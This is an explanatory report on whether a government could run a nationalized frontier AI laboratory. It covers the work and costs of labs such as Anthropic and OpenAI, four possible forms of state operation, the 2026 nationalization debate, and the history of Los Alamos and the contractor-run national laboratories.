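# State capacity to run nationalized AI laboratories

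## What running a frontier AI laboratory requires, and the forms state operation could take

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including its ability to hire, buy, build and manage. Political scientists use the term to distinguish what a government can get done from what it wants to do or may lawfully do. A frontier AI laboratory is an organization that trains AI models at or near the best level of the time. For AI, the practical question is whether a government could run such a laboratory well if it took one over or built one from nothing.

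A laboratory is nationalized when the state makes its main decisions and holds its models, even if a university employs all its researchers. A company with the state as a large shareholder can still be private by this definition. The best-known frontier laboratories in 2026 are private: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, a division of Google.

### The work, stage by stage

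Researchers begin with many ideas for improving the next model, such as changing the network's design or the mixture of data. They test these on small models first, because full-scale trials cost too much, and then have to judge which gains will survive at full size. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other development work. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 percent. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars, but they suggest that a government that budgeted for one big training run would probably have covered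 less than a quarter of the research computing it needed.

A laboratory also needs training data. Its staff gather text, code and images, license some of the material, filter out junk and duplicates, and use existing models to generate more, known as synthetic data.

The laboratory also needs a cluster: many thousands of specialized chips, wired together so that they can work on one problem, with the power and cooling to match. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the computing, money and data going into AI.)

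On the cluster the laboratory carries out the training run, the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces the model. Chips fail and network links drop, and engineers have to find the fault and restart from a saved copy. How well they do this shows up directly in the bill. Denain and Wu price a run with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

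Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 35 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 each. At 15 percent, the same run needs about 187 million chip-hours and costs $375 million. Both utilization figures fall within the range that Denain and Wu assume for this stage, so an unskilled operator could plausibly pay more than double for the same model.

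A freshly trained model mostly continues text. To make it useful, staff train it further on worked examples, then have it attempt tasks while a scoring system rewards good attempts (reinforcement learning). During and after this training, staff and outside evaluators test what the model can do, whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it takes harmful actions that nobody requested. Safety concerns can delay releases and the training of later models. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed in late 2026 that their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks.

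A laboratory needs security at every stage. It has to guard the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who copies the file has the model. Its capabilities can also leak through its product. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a group that probably includes rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

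Deployment, finally, means running the finished model for its users. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that serving them took roughly half of the company's computing in 2025. A state laboratory that worked only for the government could avoid much of that use. It would also close one of the channels through which rivals copy its models, but it would lose the income that helps pay for the rest of its computing.

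### What it costs at two laboratories

The best figures are Anthropic's, because the company filed in October 2026 to go public. Its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It spent nearly three times as much on computing and infrastructure over the same six months. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts that spending at almost $9 billion, more than the $7.3 billion spent in all of 2025.

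Anthropic's commitments are larger still. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reported up to $807 billion in contracts for computing and other infrastructure. Mint later put long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. The terms vary widely. From 2027, Anthropic can end a lease with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, whereas a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Muppidi and Hirsch note that where Anthropic has no right to cancel, it pays whether or not it uses the chips. At the end of June, it held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments.

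OpenAI's finances are less well documented. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which relays the Financial Times. It was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026), a wire report based on unnamed sources familiar with the accounts.

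The company has been more open about its computing capacity, which it reports in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the last figure is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity, and puts Anthropic at about 1.2 million. Anthropic had perhaps 1.4 gigawatts, though that figure comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its chief rival. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that some outside forecasters expect each company to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

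### Six tasks for a state operator

From this work and these figures one can derive six things that a government would have to manage.

- Hiring. Anthropic added about 4,400 people, net, in 21 months, or roughly 200 a month. A state laboratory growing at that pace would be recruiting from the same small pool as companies that offer shares.
- Vetting. Somebody has to decide who may see the weights and the methods. If the government classifies the work, each of those people needs a security clearance, an official finding, after investigation, that a person may receive classified information.
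- Keeping staff. Much of what makes a training run succeed is tacit knowledge, know-how that people and teams hold in their heads and take with them when they leave.
- Buying and running computing. US agencies depend on appropriations, laws by which Congress permits an agency to spend a sum for a purpose, usually for one year. When no budget passes, a stopgap law called a continuing resolution keeps agencies at roughly last year's spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. An agency stuck at last year's level would have had a third of that.
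- Deciding quickly. Someone must be able to drop a failing research bet, postpone a run or give notice on a lease within days, and have the standing to make it stick.
- Protecting secrets. This covers the weights, the methods and the results of experiments that failed, which would save a rival from repeating them.

Hiring many engineers may become less important. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint. These are the company's own figures from a document meant to sell shares, and volume of code is a poor measure of research. But if they are roughly right, a state operator could manage with fewer engineers and would depend more on the few people who choose which research to pursue. It would also need a current frontier model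 to write the code, which it would have from the first day if it took over an existing laboratory but not if it started from scratch.

Epoch AI estimates the computing of five laboratories, all of which are companies or parts of companies. Evidence on how states handle the six tasks therefore has to come from related cases: a wartime weapons laboratory, the national laboratories that contractors run, public supercomputers, government software projects, and the AI institutes that several states have set up.

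### Four forms of state operation

A government could set up a nationalized laboratory in at least four ways. The main difference among them is who employs the researchers, which largely determines the rules on pay and hiring.

| Form | Employer of the researchers | Pay and hiring rules | Source of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service laboratory | A government agency | Federal rules, with any exceptions Congress grants | Public purchasing |
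| Contractor-operated laboratory or FFRDC | A university, company or nonprofit | The operator's own, within the terms of its contract | Public money, often through the operator |
| Company taken over, management in place | The same company as before | The company's own, unless the state changes them | Existing leases and contracts |
| Government-led consortium | The member companies or a joint body | Each member's own, plus common project rules | Members' pooled capacity and public money |

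Clearance rules cut across the table. If the work is classified, they bind a contractor's physicist as firmly as a civil servant.

A laboratory staffed by civil servants gives ministers or agency heads the shortest line of command, with no contract or board between them and the staff. But it is fully subject to public employment law. In the United States, most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with a legal ceiling, and conflict-of-interest law limits the official work they may do on matters affecting companies whose shares they own.

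The American alternative is the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, which the government funds and a university or company runs under contract. Where the Energy Department is the owner, the agreement is called a management and operating contract. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a body that an outside organization runs to meet a sponsoring agency's long-term research need. Many laboratories are both, but some FFRDCs work in premises the government does not own. Under either arrangement the researchers are not federal employees, so the General Schedule does not apply to them. Congress still provides most of the laboratories' funding, one year at a time.

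Taking over a company with its management in place would disturb the researchers least, at least at first, because they would keep their employer, colleagues and computing cluster. The state would also take on the company's obligations, including its computing contracts, and would have to decide what happens to employees' stock options, which at Anthropic were worth about $98 billion on paper in mid-2026. Control might be hard to buy. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust will generally choose a majority of the board, and a single share held by the seven founders' company will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. A government that bought every ordinary share on the market would still be outvoted. It would need the consent of the founders and the trust, or a law that overrode them, and a takeover against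 their will might drive out the managers it meant to keep.

In a consortium, several companies would lend people, chips and perhaps models to a joint project under government leadership. Researchers might stay on their home company's payroll and terms, so colleagues could have quite different pay and loyalties. The attraction is scale. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some three and a half times what OpenAI had alone. OpenAI's own computing grew about fourfold in each of the two years before that. Pooling all five laboratories' chips, and cutting off every customer to do it, would have given the project only a little under one year of growth at OpenAI's pace.

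A government that builds a new laboratory may benefit from starting late, because it can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data and found them at MiniMax, where final runs took a larger share of the research computing, but not clearly at Z.ai. They regard the evidence as inconclusive.

### The debate in 2026

Early in the year Anthropic fell into a dispute with the Department of Defense over the military's use of its models, and people in the industry began to talk openly about nationalization. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it took people's jobs and snubbed the military. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem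 very likely on the current path. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Futurism reported both remarks and quoted the journalist Kevin Roose, who worried that the dispute was an early dress rehearsal for nationalization.

On June 5 President Trump said that the federal government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Three days later Adam Thierer argued against public control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for outright nationalization. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* drew on the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that took charge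 of power on the Tennessee River. It also described proposals for golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. A stake or a veto would not by itself nationalize a laboratory, since the company would still make the main decisions and hold the models.

The bodies that Washington has set up for AI do advisory and coordinating work. On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Force does not run a laboratory, but is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* notes that Clayton's job includes drawing up plans for responding to AI-enabled threats. In November, the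 Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate the department's AI cases and act as its main point of contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should have the authority to block training runs and releases, and OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. The companies were not asking for nationalization. Ya Libnan reported that week that Congress had passed no new law.

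## Los Alamos during the Second World War

The Los Alamos Laboratory in New Mexico designed and assembled the first atomic bombs between 1943 and 1945. It was part of the Manhattan Project, the US Army program that General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942. The Army owned the site, the University of California employed the civilian staff, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the work. Los Alamos is probably the strongest evidence that a state can run a frontier laboratory.

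The fullest account is the official one, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith 1961). David Hawkins wrote the wartime volume in 1946. He is fairly blunt about pay and purchasing, although one would expect him to be kind to the laboratory, where he had handled draft deferments and personnel security.

### An Army post with a university contract

In 1942 physicists at nine universities and institutes were doing the experiments for the bomb. Oppenheimer and his colleague John Manley soon concluded that they could not coordinate such secret work by letter and telephone. In November they chose an isolated ranch school as the site for a single laboratory.

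Groves wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory. According to Seidel's *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (1992), Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, two physicists whom Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, objected. The compromise was a contract with the University of California. In a letter of February 25, 1943, Groves and his scientific adviser, James Conant, promised that the laboratory would be civilian during the research stage. The scientists and engineers would become commissioned officers when the dangerous work of building the weapon began, in January 1944 at the earliest. Bacher came, but he submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day the laboratory became military. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the change never happened because the difficulties Groves expected from a civilian organization did not appear. The prospect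 of losing people like Bacher presumably counted too.

The University of California signed the contract to operate Los Alamos knowing little about the project. Its negotiator, Robert Underhill, learned only that the project would never employ more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. The contract dates from April 1943, after Groves and Oppenheimer had chosen the site, the equipment and many of the people, and Seidel calls it an afterthought. The university ran the payroll and the purchasing, but had nobody at Los Alamos with a say in policy. Its main contribution was to serve as a civilian employer that physicists would accept. This improvised arrangement was the origin of the contractor-operated weapons laboratory, which the United States still uses.

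Industrial companies did the same job on a much larger scale elsewhere. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, two plants enriched uranium. A Union Carbide subsidiary ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant, which Stone & Webster had built. The government owned the plants and carried the financial risk, while the companies supplied engineers and managers whom the Army could not have hired and organized in time.

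### Hiring, pay and the draft

Most American physicists were already doing war work by early 1943, so Oppenheimer recruited whole teams from other projects. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton was free because Ernest Lawrence, who led the government's work on electromagnetic separation, had cancelled the group's project in favor of his own method. Wilson's group signed up together, dismantled Harvard's cyclotron and shipped it to New Mexico. Other teams brought accelerators from Wisconsin and Illinois. Hawkins and colleagues credit this equipment with letting research start much earlier than it otherwise could have. The first plan was for about 100 scientists, but the laboratory's working population then doubled roughly every nine months.

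Los Alamos set salaries inconsistently. It put some scientists on a government scale based on their degrees and the years since they earned them. It paid others on a "no loss no gain" principle, under which an academic who had earned a ten-month salary got twelve-tenths of it. Recruits from industry therefore earned more than professors doing similar work, and technicians, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than young physicists.

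The personnel director proposed a proper salary scale in June 1943. The Army's contracting officer, who worked in Los Angeles and had a veto, did not approve it until February 1944, and in the meantime the laboratory had no promotion system. Salaries above $400 a month (very roughly $90,000 a year in 2026 money) stayed almost frozen until 1945. A new personnel director, C. D. Shane, took the job in mid-1944 on condition that he would have reasonable autonomy over salaries. He was still arguing with the contracting officer in July 1945 and resigned when the war ended.

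None of this seems to have driven many scientists away. They believed in the work, and they had few better offers, since federal wage controls bound private employers as well. The average scientific or technical employee was under thirty, so most of the men also depended on draft deferments that the laboratory helped to arrange. When the War Department stopped deferring its contractors' employees under 22 in February 1944, the Army inducted the laboratory's young specialists and sent them straight back as members of its Special Engineer Detachment. About 1,800 men of the detachment worked at Los Alamos by August 1945. In May 1945, 29 percent of the detachment's men there held college degrees. They did the same work as civilians for less money, and the married ones could not bring their wives.

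The laboratory did have to compete with other employers for machinists. Civilian machinists were scarce, and the shops fell behind in 1944. The laboratory sent out six recruiting teams in November, raised wages, paid bonuses to men who would come without their families, and got the contracting officer to make exceptions to the pay rules. By the end of June 1945 the two main shops employed 446 men. An AI researcher with offers from several companies is in a position more like these machinists' than a 1943 physicist's.

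### Clearing foreigners and Communists

Formal clearance was slow, particularly in the first months. In September 1943 the laboratory won approval to supplement it, where necessary, by having staff members vouch for one another's loyalty.

Groves was willing to override security concerns for people he thought he needed. Army security officers did not want to clear Oppenheimer, who had many past associations with Communists. On July 20, 1943, after Oppenheimer had been running the laboratory for months, Groves ordered them to clear him without delay, regardless of the information they had about him, because he was essential to the project. Hawkins, who became the contractor's security agent, had belonged to the Communist Party until 1940, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In 1954, however, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had inherited the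 bomb program, revoked Oppenheimer's clearance.

Scientists born abroad could hold the most sensitive posts at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and George Kistiakowsky, all born abroad, led three of the seven technical divisions after the 1944 reorganization. Refugees had also helped to start the bomb program. The Department of Energy names Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner among those who felt obliged to warn Americans that Germany might build a bomb first.

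Britain sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The first two reached Los Alamos in December 1943. The mission eventually included seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists, five explosives experts and two electronics experts. They worked inside almost every division instead of forming a separate British group. Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting consultant, explained why the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier one, which mattered for the bomb's design. Groves relied on the British government's assurance that it had vetted the scientists it sent.

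### Money and supplies

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, including some $58 million for Los Alamos. The War Department hid the money inside larger Army appropriations and told only a few congressional leaders, early in 1944, what it was for, so the laboratory never had to defend a budget in public.

Manufacturers in the war economy filled orders by priority rating, so money alone did not buy much. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the Army's internal history, records that the Manhattan Project started at AA-3 in July 1942, rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. Officials kept the general rating in line with other war construction to avoid attention. But the project could assign the top rating, AAA, to particular orders, and officials could also order production directly. When a group preparing for the first bomb test needed discontinued camera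 parts, the War Production Board ordered the former manufacturer to stop its current production and make them.

Daily purchasing was much clumsier. To hide the laboratory's location and purpose, the university bought through an office in Los Angeles, with branches in New York and Chicago. A supplier's question went from a branch to Los Angeles, then to Los Alamos, then to the scientist, and the answer went back the same way. The buyers did not know what the goods were for, so they could not tell which specifications mattered. Each purchase request generated about sixty pieces of paper. In May 1945, the busiest month, the offices bought more than 10,000 items for over $1 million, but they had hired no additional buyers since January 1944. The university's representative blamed the salary limits. The contracting officer agreed to adjust the buyers' pay only after Oppenheimer called a meeting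 about late deliveries.

### The change of plan in 1944

The laboratory had planned a bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to make a mass large enough to explode. In the summer of 1944 its physicists measured plutonium made in the reactor at Oak Ridge and found that too many of its atoms split spontaneously. The chain reaction in a plutonium gun would start before the two pieces came together, and the bomb would fizzle. DuPont was about to produce plutonium in quantity at Hanford, and the laboratory had no workable design for a bomb that used it.

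The alternative to the plutonium gun was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides at once. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion in August 1944. He created two divisions for it, one for the physics and one for the explosives, and reassigned chemists and physicists from the abandoned gun project. He also replaced an overloaded governing board with separate boards for administration and technical questions. When the technical board proved too slow, specialized committees took over its work. In February 1945 Groves and the senior scientists froze the main features of the design, and in March a "Cowpuncher Committee" began enforcing the schedule. The laboratory tested the plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945, less than eleven months after the reorganization.

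The state did well here at deciding quickly. One director could move people between divisions, and he answered to one general, who could pay for the change. The laboratory also had an alternative under way, because Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion since April 1943, when hardly anyone else there believed in it. The uranium gun continued as a separate and easier project. A state AI laboratory whose main line of research failed would need similar alternatives already under way, and an agency that has to justify each project every year may find them hard to protect.

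### Secrecy and spies

The Army usually told each person only what his own task required. The scientists refused to work that way, so Groves let them talk freely inside the fence in exchange for severe restrictions on contact with the outside. At a weekly colloquium, anyone with scientific training could get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Until the fall of 1944, staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in an emergency. From December 1943, official censors read their mail. Oppenheimer, not the post's commanding officer, was responsible for security policy.

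The Army kept its usual restrictions on sharing information between sites, which made it hard for the laboratory to plan. In the summer of 1943, the laboratory's estimates of when it would receive uranium and plutonium were so vague and contradictory that its governing board declared scheduling impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November.

At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theorist in the British mission, had been doing so since 1941, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had arrived at eighteen, approached Soviet agents in New York in October 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of the molds for the explosives. The authorities caught none of them during the war. Fuchs confessed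 in 1950, but prosecutors never charged Hall. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

Ending the colloquium and dividing information more strictly would still have left Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass with valuable secrets, because all three worked on implosion. Foreign birth was also a poor guide to who would spy, since Hall and Greenglass were both Americans. Espionage is a greater danger to an AI laboratory in one respect, because a spy can copy a model's weights without understanding them, whereas Fuchs had to understand the bomb to describe it.

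### After August 1945

Many of the scientists were on leave from universities. From September 1944 the laboratory gave them contracts that ran for six months and, if the project ended, until the start of the next academic year. When Japan surrendered, they went home. Oppenheimer left in October 1945, Bethe returned to Cornell, and Fermi went to Chicago. The soldiers left as the Army discharged them. The laboratory's staff fell from a wartime peak of more than 3,000 to around 1,000. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor, had to persuade people to stay at a laboratory that might close.

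The university wanted to leave as well. Seidel recounts that its president, Robert Sproul, told the Regents he would be "very happy" to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". The Army had planned to end the contract in March 1946, but Congress was still debating who should control atomic energy, and the university agreed to repeated extensions. The government had built the world's leading weapons laboratory in little more than two years without settling who would run it in peacetime.

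### How far the case carries over to AI

Three conditions helped the state recruit and keep staff at Los Alamos. The country was at war, which gave people a reason to accept low pay and a fenced town. No private company was trying to build a bomb, so a physicist who wanted to work on one had nowhere else to go. The laboratory had one defined product, and everyone could leave once it was finished. A frontier AI laboratory has to produce a better model every few months, with no obvious end point, while private rivals bid for its staff.

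The whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $36 billion in 2026 money, less than OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. Most of that money went into the plants rather than Los Alamos, much as an AI company now spends more on computing than on people. A state AI project would therefore depend at least as heavily on its industrial contractors as Groves did on DuPont and Union Carbide.

A supporter of a state laboratory could reply that a comparable emergency would loosen the rules again. During the war, Groves cleared Oppenheimer, whom his own security officers distrusted, the War Department spent billions almost without debate, and physicists got the civilian laboratory they demanded. If the government believed that a rival was close to a decisive AI system, it might well do the same, although clearance now rests on statutes and executive orders that did not exist in 1943.

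The pay dispute is the best evidence against this reply. Even in a world war, and with the top priority in the country, the laboratory waited at least eight months for an approved salary scale, and an officer in Los Angeles disputed raises until the summer of 1945. Groves and a few senior officials loosened the rules they handled themselves. Other officials worked mostly as usual, and the laboratory managed despite this because most of its scientists had no competing offers. An emergency might therefore solve an AI laboratory's funding and clearance problems sooner than its pay problem. Even then, the staff might stay only as long as they believed in the emergency.

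## National laboratories run by contractors since 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission and its successors kept the wartime arrangement, in which universities and companies ran the laboratories and factories for the government. The Department of Energy, which took over in 1977, owns 17 national laboratories and pays contractors to run 16 of them. The laboratories provide eight decades of evidence, most of it from peacetime, on how well a state can do advanced research through people it does not employ.

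All 16 are also FFRDCs, of which federal agencies sponsored 42 in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020). The Energy Department's system is large for government science but small next to a frontier AI company. In fiscal 2015 the government spent almost $19 billion on 22 of the department's contracts for laboratories and other sites, according to *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That spending was less than half of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026.

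### How a laboratory contract works

Under a management and operating contract, an outside organization runs a whole government establishment. Federal purchasing rules allow these contracts only for sites that the government owns or controls and that mainly serve an agency's major programs. The head of the agency must approve each use in writing. Only the Department of Energy has ever used them, according to its *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025).

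The department owns the land, buildings and equipment. It chooses an operator, usually by competition, and the winner generally sets up a separate company solely to run that site. The parent organizations guarantee the company's performance. The company employs the scientists, who may not supervise federal employees or decide basic government policy. Contractors employed about 100,000 people under these arrangements, compared with about 14,000 at the department itself.

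When a contract changes hands, most of the staff stay and work for the new contractor. The department therefore monitors the terms of employment closely, reviewing executives' pay and acting as steward of the pension and retiree medical plans.

Congress provides the money, usually through a line in the department's budget, and the department authorizes particular pieces of work. The contractor pays its bills from a special bank account, and the Treasury covers its checks overnight, so it needs little capital of its own. Because the government reimburses its allowable costs, it also carries little of the risk of cost overruns. In return, it has to tie its accounts to the department's and submit to the department's auditors. It can take work from other customers only as far as its contract allows.

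The operator may also earn a fee on top of its costs. For a laboratory, department officials first decide whether any fee is appropriate. If it is, they start from a schedule based on the size of the work, adjust for difficulty and risk, and cap the result at 75 percent of what they would offer the operator of a facility such as a weapons factory. The operator usually has to earn the fee by meeting goals for the year. Officials grade its performance and pay a corresponding share.

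High ratings can also lengthen the contract. In a sample clause that the Department of Energy offers its contracting officers, an operator starts with five years. Two consecutive ratings of "Outstanding" add two years, and each further one in a row adds another, up to a total of 20 years. An "Excellent" rating leaves the term unchanged, a "Good" rating shortens it by a year, and after a "Marginal" rating the department may also start looking for a new operator. The department expects to pay a lower fee in return for the chance of extra years, and suggests cutting it by about 1 percent for each year on offer. A $60 million fee would therefore fall to $51 million for an operator that could earn 15 more years.

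The Department of Energy's program offices in Washington decide what research to fund. The department also issues directives on matters from nuclear safety to personnel, which a clause in the contract requires the laboratory's operator to follow. A federal site office next to the laboratory checks compliance. At the ten laboratories of the Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, the site office's manager is the official link between the department and the operator, according to the department's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracting*.

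In principle, the government decides what the laboratory should do and the contractor decides how to do it. A commission on the national laboratories described the arrangement this way in a 2015 report to the Department of Energy. Much of the later trouble has come from officials also deciding how the work is done.

### The University of California, 1943–2007

The University of California ran Los Alamos for 63 years without ever having to compete for the contract. It also ran Livermore, which the Atomic Energy Commission opened in 1952 after Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed to design new warheads and criticized each other's work. The government had created and paid for this rivalry, which gave officials a second opinion on designs that nobody outside the classified world could judge. The commission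 recommended that the department take the same approach to research in general, letting laboratories compete in the early stages of a new field and consolidating the work once one approach looks best.

The University of California treated the laboratories largely as a public service. By the end of its contract at Los Alamos, it could earn at most about $9 million a year there. Its name and pension helped with recruitment.

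The University of California lost the contract to run Los Alamos because of a series of security and management failures. In 1999 the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified data, and the judge apologized for the nine months he had spent in solitary confinement. That year two hard drives with nuclear weapons data vanished from a vault and turned up behind a photocopier. Congress responded to the 1999 security scare by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department, to oversee the weapons laboratories.

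The next failures were in purchasing. In late 2002 Los Alamos fired two investigators who had been looking into theft by employees. The laboratory's director resigned soon after, and in April 2003 the energy secretary announced that he would open the contract to competition.

In July 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos showed two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Pete Nanos, a retired admiral, halted nearly all work at the laboratory of some 12,000 people. Groups restarted in stages after safety and security reviews, and the riskiest work resumed only in early 2005. By then investigators had concluded that the missing disks had never existed and that only bar codes had been made for them. The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $120 million, while NNSA's estimate was as high as $370 million. NNSA also withheld about two-thirds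 of the university's fee for the year.

Nanos worked for the contractor, so Washington did not directly order the shutdown, but he acted under political pressure after five years of scandals, with the contract about to go out to bid. An AI laboratory under the same pressure could easily react to a suspected leak in the same way. No competitor was about to overtake Los Alamos during the months it was stopped, but OpenAI's computing capacity tripled in 2025, so a frontier AI laboratory that stopped for half a year would probably be well behind when it restarted.

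### Company-led consortia, 2006–2018

The department wanted operators with stronger business management and offered much more money to attract them. In December 2005 it awarded Los Alamos to a company formed by the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other industrial contractors, which beat a team led by Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. The new company took over in June 2006. It could earn up to $79 million a year, roughly nine times what the university had earned, and good ratings could extend its contract to twenty years. A similar group, with Bechtel and the university again the main partners, took over Livermore in October 2007.

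Most employees kept their jobs but left the university's payroll. Those with enough service could choose between a pension modeled on the university's and a package based on a retirement savings account. New hires could get only the savings account. Many older employees retired before the handover, some to be sure of the pension they had already earned.

The new arrangement also cost more to run. Besides the larger fee, Los Alamos had to pay New Mexico's tax on business receipts, from which the university had been exempt. Livermore's budget was falling while its costs were rising. In May 2008 its managers laid off about 440 permanent employees, having already cut several hundred temporary and contract workers. Former employees sued, and in 2015 the operator settled with about 130 of them for $37 million. When Los Alamos's budget fell in 2012, it avoided compulsory layoffs by paying 557 people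 to leave.

It is hard to say how much of this the change of contractor caused, because federal budgets would have squeezed both laboratories anyway. But the fee and the taxes came out of the same appropriations as the research, and the staff had lost a public university as their employer without gaining the shares or bonuses a private company might have given them.

The larger fee did not prevent another serious failure. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the government's underground repository in New Mexico and released radioactive material. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository closed for almost three years. Los Alamos's operator received about a tenth of the $63.4 million it could have earned for that fiscal year, and NNSA later decided to put the contract out to bid again.

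In November 2018 a nonprofit group made up of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organization Battelle took over Los Alamos, and Bechtel left. The company-led group at Livermore stayed. The government had shown that it could replace the management of a weapons laboratory, twice in twelve years, while most of the scientists went on with their work. This is an advantage of the contract. But after paying for industrial management at Los Alamos, the department had gone back to universities and a nonprofit.

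### What the reviews found

Two outside bodies examined the system in the mid-2010s. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led a congressional panel on the nuclear weapons complex that reported in November 2014. A year later, the commission on the national laboratories reported on all 17.

Mies (2016) wrote in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies* that trust between officials and contractors at the weapons laboratories had eroded over two decades, and that their relationship had become a distant, occasionally hostile one between customer and contractor. His panel blamed the award fees in particular. In an explanation quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE*, the panel said that the government hired people to track the fee, and the contractors then hired people to produce assessments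 to justify it.

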